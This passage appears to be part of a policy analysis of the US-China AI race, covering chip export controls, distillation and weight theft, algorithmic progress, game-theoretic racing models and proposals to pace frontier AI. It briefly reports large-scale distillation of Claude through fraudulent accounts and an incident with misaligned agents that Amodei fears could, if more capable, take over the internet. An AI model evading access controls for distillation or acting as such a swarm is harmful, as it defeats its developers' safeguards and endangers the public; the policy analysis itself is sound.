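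The new rule applies above 12 million points of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chips' computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores just under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier for a good chip, 760 could repeat Kimi K2's main training run in about four months, but would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. So a Chinese company that stayed under the threshold could still train a respectable model abroad, but not a frontier one.

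Enforcement will be difficult. Data centres that share work as a single system count together towards the threshold, so inspectors will have to decide which ones are operating that way. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, but operators can switch the same chips to training language models. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so any effect on Chinese models would not appear before 2027.

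### Have the controls helped Huawei?

Critics say the controls gave Huawei a captive market. Before the controls, Nvidia claimed about 95% of the Chinese market. In 2025 it had 55% and Chinese chipmakers had 41%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*, and Huang has since said Nvidia's share is zero. Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. Bernstein Research expects China to supply 55% of its own AI chips by 2027 and to have more capacity than demand by 2028, according to Forkast.

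Bernstein's estimate is compatible with Epoch's 1% because Bernstein compares Chinese supply with Chinese demand, while Epoch compares Huawei with Nvidia. A country can make all the chips its companies order and still have very little compute, if those companies order few because the chips are poor or because they cannot raise as much money as American companies. Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would matter a great deal to Nvidia's shareholders, but it would not by itself bring China any nearer to the frontier.

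It's also doubtful how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. When Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip. McGuire is almost certain that this was a negotiating tactic to get better chips. Alternatively, Beijing may have wanted its own chip industry even if that held back its AI companies, in which case it would have protected Huawei under any American policy, though with less urgency.

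JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that American chip companies are arguing in Washington that restrictions cut the revenue they need to stay at the frontier. Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. But McGuire points out that it can barely keep up with American demand, so a chip it cannot sell in China goes to someone else. The companies' argument would be much stronger if demand slumped.

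The shortage also pushes Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. This is the best of the objections, because DeepSeek and Moonshot have done remarkable work on few chips. But they publish many of their methods, and an American company can apply them on seven times as many chips. And in December 2025, DeepSeek again named access to compute as its biggest constraint.

Until about 2030, the controls therefore look like a large net loss for China. Their effect after that is unknown. Huawei plans to start stacking layers of circuitry in its AI chips in 2030 to get round the limits of its factories, and a Chinese chip industry that developed under American controls might by then be hard to hold back. How much this should worry Washington depends on whether AI's most important years come before or after 2030, which Ding and Amodei disagree about.

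### Distillation and theft

Distilling a rival's model is most useful in post-training, where good worked examples of coding or long tasks are expensive to produce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had disguised their access to OpenAI's models.

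Beijing denies such charges. DeepSeek responded to an earlier one in 2025, when it published details of R1's training. It said it had trained the underlying model on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that the model might have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models because some of those pages contained their answers. This is plausible, since the internet contains a lot of chatbot output, but it does not address what Anthropic says it saw a year later in its own records, which outsiders cannot check.

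If the average exchange were 2,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Moonshot used to pre-train K2. So distillation cannot replace pre-training, the expensive first stage. It might still save months of work in post-training, where a small amount of excellent data can make a large difference. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to explain much of its progress.

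Kimi K3's results are roughly what one would expect from heavy distillation. It was strong at building websites, which Claude will supply many good examples of, and weak at turning software flaws into attacks, which American models often refuse to help with. But a company that cared more about websites than hacking would have produced the same pattern.

Someone who stole a model's weights would not need to imitate it. The weights of a model as large as K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and an ordinary fast office connection could transfer them in about six hours. That would end the lead in that model, but the thief would still need chips to run it and researchers to build the next one. Theft would therefore let a follower catch up once, whereas distillation can help it repeatedly.

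The best-documented theft involved designs rather than model weights. In January 2026 a California jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI supercomputers to benefit China. The November rule removed a never-enforced export classification for model weights, but this makes little difference to theft, which bypasses export licensing.

### Papers, people and power stations

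Ideas move between the two countries more freely than chips. Moonshot trained K2 with a modified version of Muon, a training method that the American researcher Keller Jordan had posted online in 2024, and based the model's architecture on DeepSeek's. Since Chinese developers publish their weights and methods, each can build on the others' best work. The three leading American companies keep many of their discoveries to themselves, so all three have to work some of them out separately. American companies can read the Chinese papers too, but they gain less because they are usually ahead.

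Nobody has measured this effect well. American companies could reduce it by publishing less, and to some extent they already have, but this hurts outside researchers who study safety.

Researchers know things that no paper contains, such as which experiments failed. Chhabra told the Senate that China produces far more science and engineering graduates than the United States, and that its supply of researchers is less exposed to disruption because the United States relies on people from abroad, many of them Chinese. Making Chinese researchers unwelcome is one of the few ways Washington could quickly shrink its own lead, because some of them would take what they know to Beijing or Hangzhou.

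China has a very large advantage in energy. According to Chhabra, it added more than 400 gigawatts of net generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. The same figures put China's reserve capacity at 80 to 100% above what it needs, compared with about 15% in American regional grids. Much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which on average produce well below their maximum, but the gap is still very large.

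China's advantage in electricity has so far counted for little at the frontier, because electricity is not much use for AI without chips. But it does let Huawei compensate for weak chips by wiring more of them together. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. This wastes power, but China has power to spare. Energy would matter far more if American companies had chips they couldn't power. JPMorganChase already lists the energy gap, along with exposed supply chains, as a limit on the American lead in hardware.

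### Does algorithmic progress make chips less important?

Algorithmic progress means getting the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train this year would take 1.7 × 10^25 next year and under 3 × 10^24 the year after. Such estimates tend to include every improvement that doesn't come from using more compute, such as better training data.

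On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many took far fewer, according to Phoenix's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

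*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for plans to control AI by controlling compute. Vladimir Nesov, another user, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, 20,000 H100s, or 1% of the compute in China, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about five months, so chip controls cannot stop a Chinese company from completing a run of that size.

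They can still affect how long China takes to match a given American model. Multiply a country's compute by the efficiency of its algorithms to get its effective compute. Epoch AI finds that the processing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, so with a sixfold gain in efficiency, effective compute grows about 15 times a year. If both countries have the same algorithms, then:

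lag in years = ln(ratio of compute) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

For a ratio of seven, this gives ln 7 / ln 15 ≈ 0.72 years, or almost nine months. That is slightly more than most tests show, but fairly close for such a crude model. The difference suggests that Chinese developers get some extra help from distillation or from good ideas of their own.

The same formula can be used to estimate roughly how much the controls add to the lead. If China would have had a third as much compute as the United States without them, its lag would have been about five months, so the controls would account for nearly four of the nine months. The formula also shows how ambitious Anthropic's target is. With shared algorithms, a 12-month lead requires 15 times the rival's compute, and a 24-month lead requires 225 times. No chip policy will produce a 225-fold advantage soon, so a 24-month lead would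 have to come mostly from keeping algorithms and model outputs away from China.

So faster algorithmic progress makes a hardware advantage worth fewer months if both sides share the algorithms. If they don't, the side that discovers more pulls away, and discovering algorithms takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers who lack chips cannot find out which of their ideas work. He uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

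software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With equal labour and a seventh of the compute, a country would make progress at 42% of the leader's speed. The gap would be wider if AI did the research. AI researchers run on chips, so a country with a seventh of the compute might have only a seventh as many of them, and its speed would then fall to a seventh of the leader's. The exponents are one researcher's estimates, and models other than Greenblatt's are possible. But the direction of the effect seems right, and it implies that automated AI research will make chips more important.

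Some algorithms also work better for those with more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the example of designs like K2's, which use only some of their parameters for each token. He supposes, with invented numbers, that such a design saves 10% on a tiny training run but makes a large one four times as efficient. A Chinese company with less compute than OpenAI could read about the design on the day it was published and still gain less from it.

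Algorithmic progress therefore weakens the argument that chip controls can keep China from building a model of a given capability. The argument that the controls slow Chinese research largely holds. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, though he works for a company that has long campaigned for the controls.

### How much does China depend on American progress?

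China's dependence is clearest in hardware. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* found only two models trained on Chinese chips among the Chinese-developed models it had counted by 2025. That is changing. DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei's chips, and Meituan used only Chinese chips for its June model, though Chinese chips have themselves contained much foreign silicon.

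Dependence on American ideas is harder to judge. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it kept most of the method secret. It hid the model's full reasoning from users and did not explain how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, and its published account shows that R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error, without worked examples to copy. DeepSeek did not need OpenAI's method, but knowing that a working method existed saved it from using scarce chips on approaches that would have failed.

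JPMorganChase argues that China can innovate as well as imitate, and R1 supports this. Yet no Chinese company has clearly been the first to reach a major new level of general capability. A country that did half of the world's important AI research and kept pace in chips would probably lead some of the time.

Holding back models provides a rough test of how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. Phoenix reports that Anthropic has three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one is well ahead of Fable 5.2. Chinese developers cannot send questions to these models, so if they depend heavily on distillation, their progress should slow while American companies hold back their best models and pick up again after each release. The gap in released models did widen in the autumn, but Chinese companies were also worrying about their access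 to foreign chips at the time, and a few months of data cannot separate the two causes.

The answer matters most to a leader considering a pause. In the earlier example of an eight-month lead and a year's pause, the rival finished four months ahead. The rival can cover the first eight months by copying what the leader has already built, but after that it has to make its own advances. If half of its algorithmic progress had come from the leader, its effective compute would now grow about six times a year instead of 15. It would then advance at two-thirds of its old speed and end the year less than three months ahead instead of four. If all of its algorithmic progress had come from the leader, its effective compute would grow only as fast as its stock of chips, and it would end the year about six weeks ahead.

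## What do formal models say about racing and safety?

Earlier estimates of what a country would lose by pausing took the rival's behaviour as given. Researchers use formal models to work out what each side would do if it knew the other was choosing too. In most of these models, competitors take more risk than they would if they could decide together. Results differ on whether better information, more safety research or a longer lead makes a race safer, mainly because the models start from different assumptions.

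### One table, two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. The country that develops AGI first receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country reduces both countries' payoffs by c, the harm they expect from a shared catastrophe.

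Suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of coming first. If both hold back, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus the shared cost. With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
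| US holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| US accelerates | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The United States does better by accelerating whether China holds back (7 instead of 6) or accelerates (5 instead of 3). The same is true for China, so both accelerate and get 5, although each would get 6 if both held back.

With a shared cost of 4, the same table looks like this:

| | China holds back | China accelerates |
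|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| US accelerates | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. The United States now does best by holding back if China does, but it should still accelerate if China accelerates. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, and both countries prefer the one in which they both hold back.

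The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, which is 2 in this example. The table also shows that holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will hold back is greater than that gain divided by c, the shared cost. If the shared cost is 4, each country must think the other is more than 50% likely to hold back. If it is 20, the threshold falls to 10%.

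How likely does a catastrophe have to be? *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on LessWrong, gives a simple rule for a choice between building superintelligence and not building it. If nobody builds it, both sides get zero. The game becomes a stag hunt when:

chance of catastrophe > value of winning / (value of winning + harm of catastrophe)

The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if it is nine times as bad. One reader objected that a leader who hopes AI will save him from dying of old age may value winning enormously, which would raise the threshold.

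A more serious problem is that restraint requires both governments to put the risk above the threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 10%, and that Washington puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but Beijing puts it at 5%. Beijing will build regardless of what Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, will build too. Public warnings like the one in *Qiushi* therefore matter only if they reflect what Chinese leaders believe, and they are weak evidence of that.

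Countries can also change course, so Abraham and colleagues let them choose again in each round, with some chance that AGI arrives in any round. If only the final payoff counts, and each country will accelerate for good once it sees the other do so, then under the first table's payoffs a country that cheats can expect 7 if AGI arrives in that round and 5 if it doesn't. Staying restrained gives it 6. Restraint is therefore stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below half, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. A government that thinks AGI is imminent has little reason to fear retaliation, because AGI will probably arrive before its rival can respond.

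Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that repeated play, powerful new weapons and the option of attacking first all make the competition worse. In Root's model, too, a large enough shared risk could make cooperation possible.

### Racing to the precipice

In those games a country either races or doesn't. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, let competitors choose how careful to be. Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

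score = capability − safety level

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the follower can overtake it only by going just below s − Δ. The follower would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e). It will not try to overtake as long as:

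s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ / e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity. If its lead is at least as large as the enmity, it chooses complete safety.

For example, suppose the leader's capability is 1.4, the follower's is 1.0 and enmity is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. Its score is 0.9. The follower could beat that only by cutting its own safety level to just below 0.1. Its expected payoff would then be about 0.1, which is no more than it gets by letting the leader win. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the follower could have won with a level of just under 0.2. Its expected payoff would then have been just under 0.2, compared with 0.12 from losing.

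In the model, halving the lead to 0.2 would raise the chance of disaster to 75%, while halving the enmity to 0.4 would remove the risk entirely. The model therefore supports keeping the United States well ahead and, equally, making the two countries less afraid of each other's success. It cannot show how many months of lead are worth a given amount of safety, because it measures capability and safety on one invented scale.

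The model also assumes that the leader will use its whole advantage for safety. Unlike real companies, the leader in the model has no other use for a lead, because it gains nothing from finishing earlier or winning by a wider margin.

### Why knowing more can raise the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that more information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. They draw each team's capability at random from a range between zero and a maximum, μ. A higher μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

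- 0% if no team knows any capability, even its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if each team knows both

A team that knows neither team's capability has to decide based on its average chances. Cutting its safety level by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point, but also makes a disaster one point more likely in the half of cases in which it would have won anyway. In this example the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams choose complete safety. When the teams know both capabilities, a leader with a rival close behind knows it would lose the race by being cautious, so it reduces safety. A leader that is well ahead can be completely safe, but it would have chosen complete safety without the information too.

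The order changes if enmity and the range of capabilities are both halved. The same formulas then give a risk of 0% when teams know nothing about capabilities, 56% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each knows everyone's. Teams that know only their own capability would therefore be safer if they told each other. Complete ignorance is still safest, but the United States and China can hardly achieve it, because their companies publish test results and anyone can download most of China's best models.

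Another kind of information makes restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the best AI system is ahead of safety knowledge. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

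In their model, a firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β. Safety improves at a speed g, as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. In the simplest version, the danger is the same however far the best model is ahead of safety, and two cutoffs decide what happens:

- lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)
- upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Below the lower cutoff, firms cannot sustain pacing. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable, much as in a stag hunt. Above the upper cutoff, only pacing is stable, because even a leader whose rival never slows down would gain by pausing briefly. If α is 2, β is 1 and safety improves at half the firms' maximum speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety improves at 90% of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Firms then lose little growth by waiting for safety to catch up, so a much smaller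 danger is enough to make them wait.

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that firms can keep new models private for a time. A firm can use this period to build a lead before its rival notices and responds. If the danger is moderate, firms keep pacing only when this period is short enough, but if the danger is great enough, they keep pacing however long it lasts. Anthropic's unreleased models are an example of such hidden capability.

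The two findings are compatible because Armstrong's teams learn their positions and then choose once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other's conduct and can retaliate. Washington or Beijing might be tempted to cut corners on safety if a precise estimate of the lead showed that the race was close. Each would find it easier to hold back if it had evidence that the other was keeping to a slower pace, though such evidence requires some means of verification.

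### When safety research makes a race riskier

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms pace more readily when safety research goes faster. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes a case in which faster safety research has the opposite effect. Two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. Waiting gives it a chance to learn more, and a state that reaches the third and highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Losing lowers a state's utility by its level of enmity, which is always less than 1, and a disaster lowers both states' utility by 1.

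In one example, the leader is at the second level, the laggard is at the first and enmity is 0.3. Their choices depend on the chance that the most powerful version causes a disaster each time a state uses it. If the chance is below about 17%, both states always use it. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold off until it catches up. Above about 20%, the leader can hold off too, and if the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version.

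Suppose the risk from the most powerful version starts at 25%. With the paper's other settings, the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 4%, because neither state uses that version until it is completely safe. If researchers then cut the risk to 15%, both states use it straight away, and the chance of disaster rises to about 16%. Even cutting the risk to 6% would leave the race more dangerous than it was at 25%.

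These figures are for the safest equilibrium available in each case, and they assume that researchers make only the most powerful version safer. The result also depends on states knowing the risks and responding to them. If leaders underestimate the danger, or would deploy regardless, better safety research helps. It also helps more reliably when enmity is high, because the states are more likely to be using the most dangerous version already. Stafford and colleagues don't oppose safety research, but they suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the risk substantially, or make the weaker version safer so that states choose it instead.

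*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that a longer lead is not always safer. The most dangerous rival is one that is behind, badly wants to win, and has technology good enough to gamble on. When enmity is high, the world can become safer if such a rival catches up, because it can then compete without taking the worst risks, or if it falls so far behind that it gives up.

In Armstrong's model the follower never wins, because the leader always does just enough to stay ahead. In the US-China race, the follower might get lucky. Chinese developers seem capable enough to take that gamble, so China's behaviour depends heavily on how badly Beijing would take an American victory. If Beijing would mind very much, a wider American lead might at first make China more reckless, and make it give up only if the lead kept growing.

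A leader can help a laggard without giving away its lead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. They find that rivals can sometimes keep this bargain without outside enforcement, depending partly on the size of the gap between them.

### Three labs and one prize

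*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three competing companies in one country, with no foreign rival, and gives results in months and percentages. The race starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI is better than top human experts in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable, uses 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest.

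A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. The labs also compete for a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Gan takes two further inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assuming that the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result.

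The model's main finding is how differently a racing lab and an industry-wide rule treat one more month of delay. A lab will accept the delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

With three labs (N), a monthly discount rate (r) of 0.25%, a contest strength (κ) of 7.5% and a prize that makes up half of everything at stake (π), a lab acting alone would accept a month's delay only if it reduced risk by about 8.3% (0.75% + 7.5%). Under a rule that bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough to justify the delay. The lab requires more when it acts alone because it counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, and because its delay would give its rivals a better chance at the prize, which a shared delay would not.

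| Rule | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Labs race | 75.0% |
| Labs race, each spending 25% of compute on safety | 53.6% |
| Labs coordinate, with a delay of at most 12 months | 47% |
| Labs coordinate, each spending 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| Labs coordinate, each spending 25% on safety | 4.1% |

If the labs coordinate while keeping safety at 5%, the 18 months stretch to 69. A safety requirement without a speed limit achieves much less, because the labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. One lab slowing to the coordinated pace on its own also achieves little. Its rivals cut their capability research only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

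The model probably exaggerates both extremes. Its labs earn nothing from serving customers, so when each must devote 25% of its compute to safety, they put the rest into research and serve nobody, whereas real labs need the revenue. At the other extreme, coordinating labs devote only 0.06% of their compute to capability research and finish in 69 months only because compute keeps doubling every six months. Compute would grow nearly 3,000-fold in that time, and it's hard to see who would pay for that growth while the labs were barely using the compute for research.

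The results also depend on safety research making steady progress. If it made none, a delay would only prolong the danger, and even labs that coordinated would not slow down. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, coordination would cut it to 3.8%, a much smaller benefit.

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms will race even when they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. This matters for China, where dozens of companies can build competitive models. If a government restrained only the best-known ones, others might take their place.

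The two-lab case is not a model of the United States and China. Gan's labs have equal compute and want the same commercial prize, while the two countries have very unequal compute and fear military defeat. A government can also order all its companies to slow down, which no lab can do to its competitors. It has more reason than a company to count the deaths of its citizens as a loss, which should make it more cautious, though fear of the other government could outweigh that.

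### Which assumptions can anyone check?

The RAND table treats the countries as equals, so it leaves out the lead, which is among the easier things to observe, at least roughly. Suppose the United States has a 90% chance of coming first when both countries choose the same pace. Accelerating alone would raise that to 95%, while China could raise its own chance from 10% to 25% by accelerating alone. With the same prizes as before, the United States would gain only 0.4 from this and China would gain 1.2. Restraint would then be stable with any shared cost above 1.2, compared with 2 for equal countries. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a leader should worry more about its rival's temptation to race than about its own.

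Enmity is crucial in both Armstrong and colleagues' and Stafford and colleagues' models, but nobody can measure it directly. Governments can learn something about it from what a rival gives up to avoid losing, though a merely ambitious country may behave in much the same way. It is also unknown how much speed a developer gains by neglecting safety. Companies could help estimate this by reporting how long their safety tests delay each model.

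Observers can see some of the conditions under which safety research could backfire. If companies are holding back their most dangerous models, as Anthropic did when it first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, better safeguards may lead them to release those models. The total risk could then rise or fall, depending on how good the safeguards are. If companies already release everything they build, safety improvements are much more likely to only reduce risk.

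Each company knows how long it waits between building an AI model and deploying it, and a government could require its own companies to disclose this delay. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the speed at which safety knowledge improves matters just as much as the delay, but it has no agreed measure. Companies also know the compute shares that Gan uses, and regulators could ask for them.

The chance of catastrophe is the hardest number to check and has the most influence on the results. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%, while one forecasting group put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. These estimates are not directly comparable to the model's figure, which assumes a full-speed race. But if the chance at full speed were below about 12%, the labs would want to spend more than half their compute on capability research even without a prize to compete for,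 and Gan's explanation of the race would fail.

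## Can a lead be spent on safety?

A country that is ahead can slow down, use the time to make its AI systems safer, and speed up again before its rival catches up. The American lead could allow a delay of some months, but probably not the year or two that Dario Amodei hopes for unless China slowed down too. American companies have so far used hardly any of their lead for this purpose.

### Aschenbrenner's margin

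Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and that huge numbers of automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year or less. He argued that safety methods that worked on one generation of models could fail on the next during this period, and that a developer whose rival was two months behind would have to continue despite that risk. A developer with a lead of a year or two could give up some of it to work on preventing misalignment.

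Aschenbrenner therefore saw racing now and taking care later as parts of the same plan. He wanted American companies to guard their model weights and research secrets much more closely, partly so that the US would still have a lead to spend on safety. The obvious drawback is that hurrying now brings the dangerous period forward and leaves less time to prepare for it.

A critic in Lawfare, a national security publication, replied that AI researchers in a survey gave even odds of automating work like their own only by 2060. With that much time, a government would not need desperate measures. The reply is much less convincing now. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows it down.

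### A letter, a report and an essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping all development. The employees wanted the tools developed in case the world needs them, but did not ask anyone to start pacing. They argued that automated AI research might outrun people's ability to control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

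Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Kaplan of Anthropic signed the open letter. Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* also lists Amodei as a signatory and quotes Anthropic's endorsement. These people know better than most how fast AI is moving. However, the letter asked for tools and did not commit them to any action, though some of them could have slowed their own companies.

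The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the letter in August, when it had more than 1,300 signatures. IFP found support for the claim that companies are getting close to automating AI research. The length of software tasks that AI could complete, measured by how long they would take a person, was doubling roughly every seven months. But Epoch AI's tests did not yet show general progress speeding up. IFP thought the letter's other claims, that automation is dangerous and that pacing is a good response, relied more on qualitative argument.

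IFP proposed an "if-then" version of pacing. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm, and at what level. A company that crossed a threshold would then have incentives to move chips and staff from that research into serving customers, building applications or improving safety. AI might still advance much faster than it does today. Seven of IFP's 23 recommendations would lengthen the American lead, through measures such as tighter chip controls, better protection of weights and more electricity. Like Aschenbrenner, IFP wants the US to have a lead, but it would decide later whether to use it for safety.

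Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing that companies must actually slow down. The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident moved him because he thinks that a swarm of agents just as misaligned but more capable could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
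2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei says the steps need not happen strictly in this order, though a speed limit would be hard to enforce without somebody inside the companies to check it. The second step spends the lead. If the third succeeded, China would slow down too and the lead could remain intact.

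### How many months does a lead buy?

The calculation needs only the length of the lead, the length of the pause and the follower's speed during it, as a share of its usual pace:

lead left = lead − (pause × follower's speed)

If a country with a seven-month lead pauses for six months, it keeps a one-month lead as long as the follower maintains its pace. If the follower slows by half because it learns less from the leader, it makes only three months' progress, and the leader stays four months ahead. The longest pause the leader can take before the follower draws level is the lead divided by the follower's speed, expressed as a fraction of its original pace.

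| Lead | Follower's speed | Lead left after a six-month pause | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Full | 1 month | 7 months |
| 7 months | Two-thirds | 3 months | 10.5 months |
| 7 months | Half | 4 months | 14 months |
| 4 months | Full | None (2 months behind) | 4 months |
| 4 months | Half | 1 month | 8 months |

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which came out a week after the employees' letter, gives a reason to expect some slowing in China if American companies hold back. Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. They would surely slow eventually, but they may not in the first six months, while they can still copy what American companies have already built. To slow them from the first day, American companies would also have to withhold their newest models, block distillation and secure their weights. A cautious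 government would plan on having one month of its lead left and not count on more.

Slowing down uses up a lead just as stopping does. If the leader works at half speed for a year while the follower works at full speed, the follower gains six months, the same as if the leader had stopped for six months.

Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. With a seven-month lead, American restraint alone can add a year only if China advances at no more than 58% of its usual speed, and two years only if it advances at no more than 29%. His second step is therefore unlikely to gain that much time without the third step or a much longer lead.

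The table also shows the risk of overestimating the lead. A government that believes it is seven months ahead, but is really four, could come out of a six-month pause two months behind. It would be safer to pause for a month or two, measure the lead again, and then decide whether to extend the pause.

The AI Futures Project wants to save most of the delay for late in the automation of AI research, when going too fast is most dangerous and the available models can help most with safety work. A month of delay then may well be worth several now, but nobody can be sure when that stage has begun.

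### Six weeks or three days?

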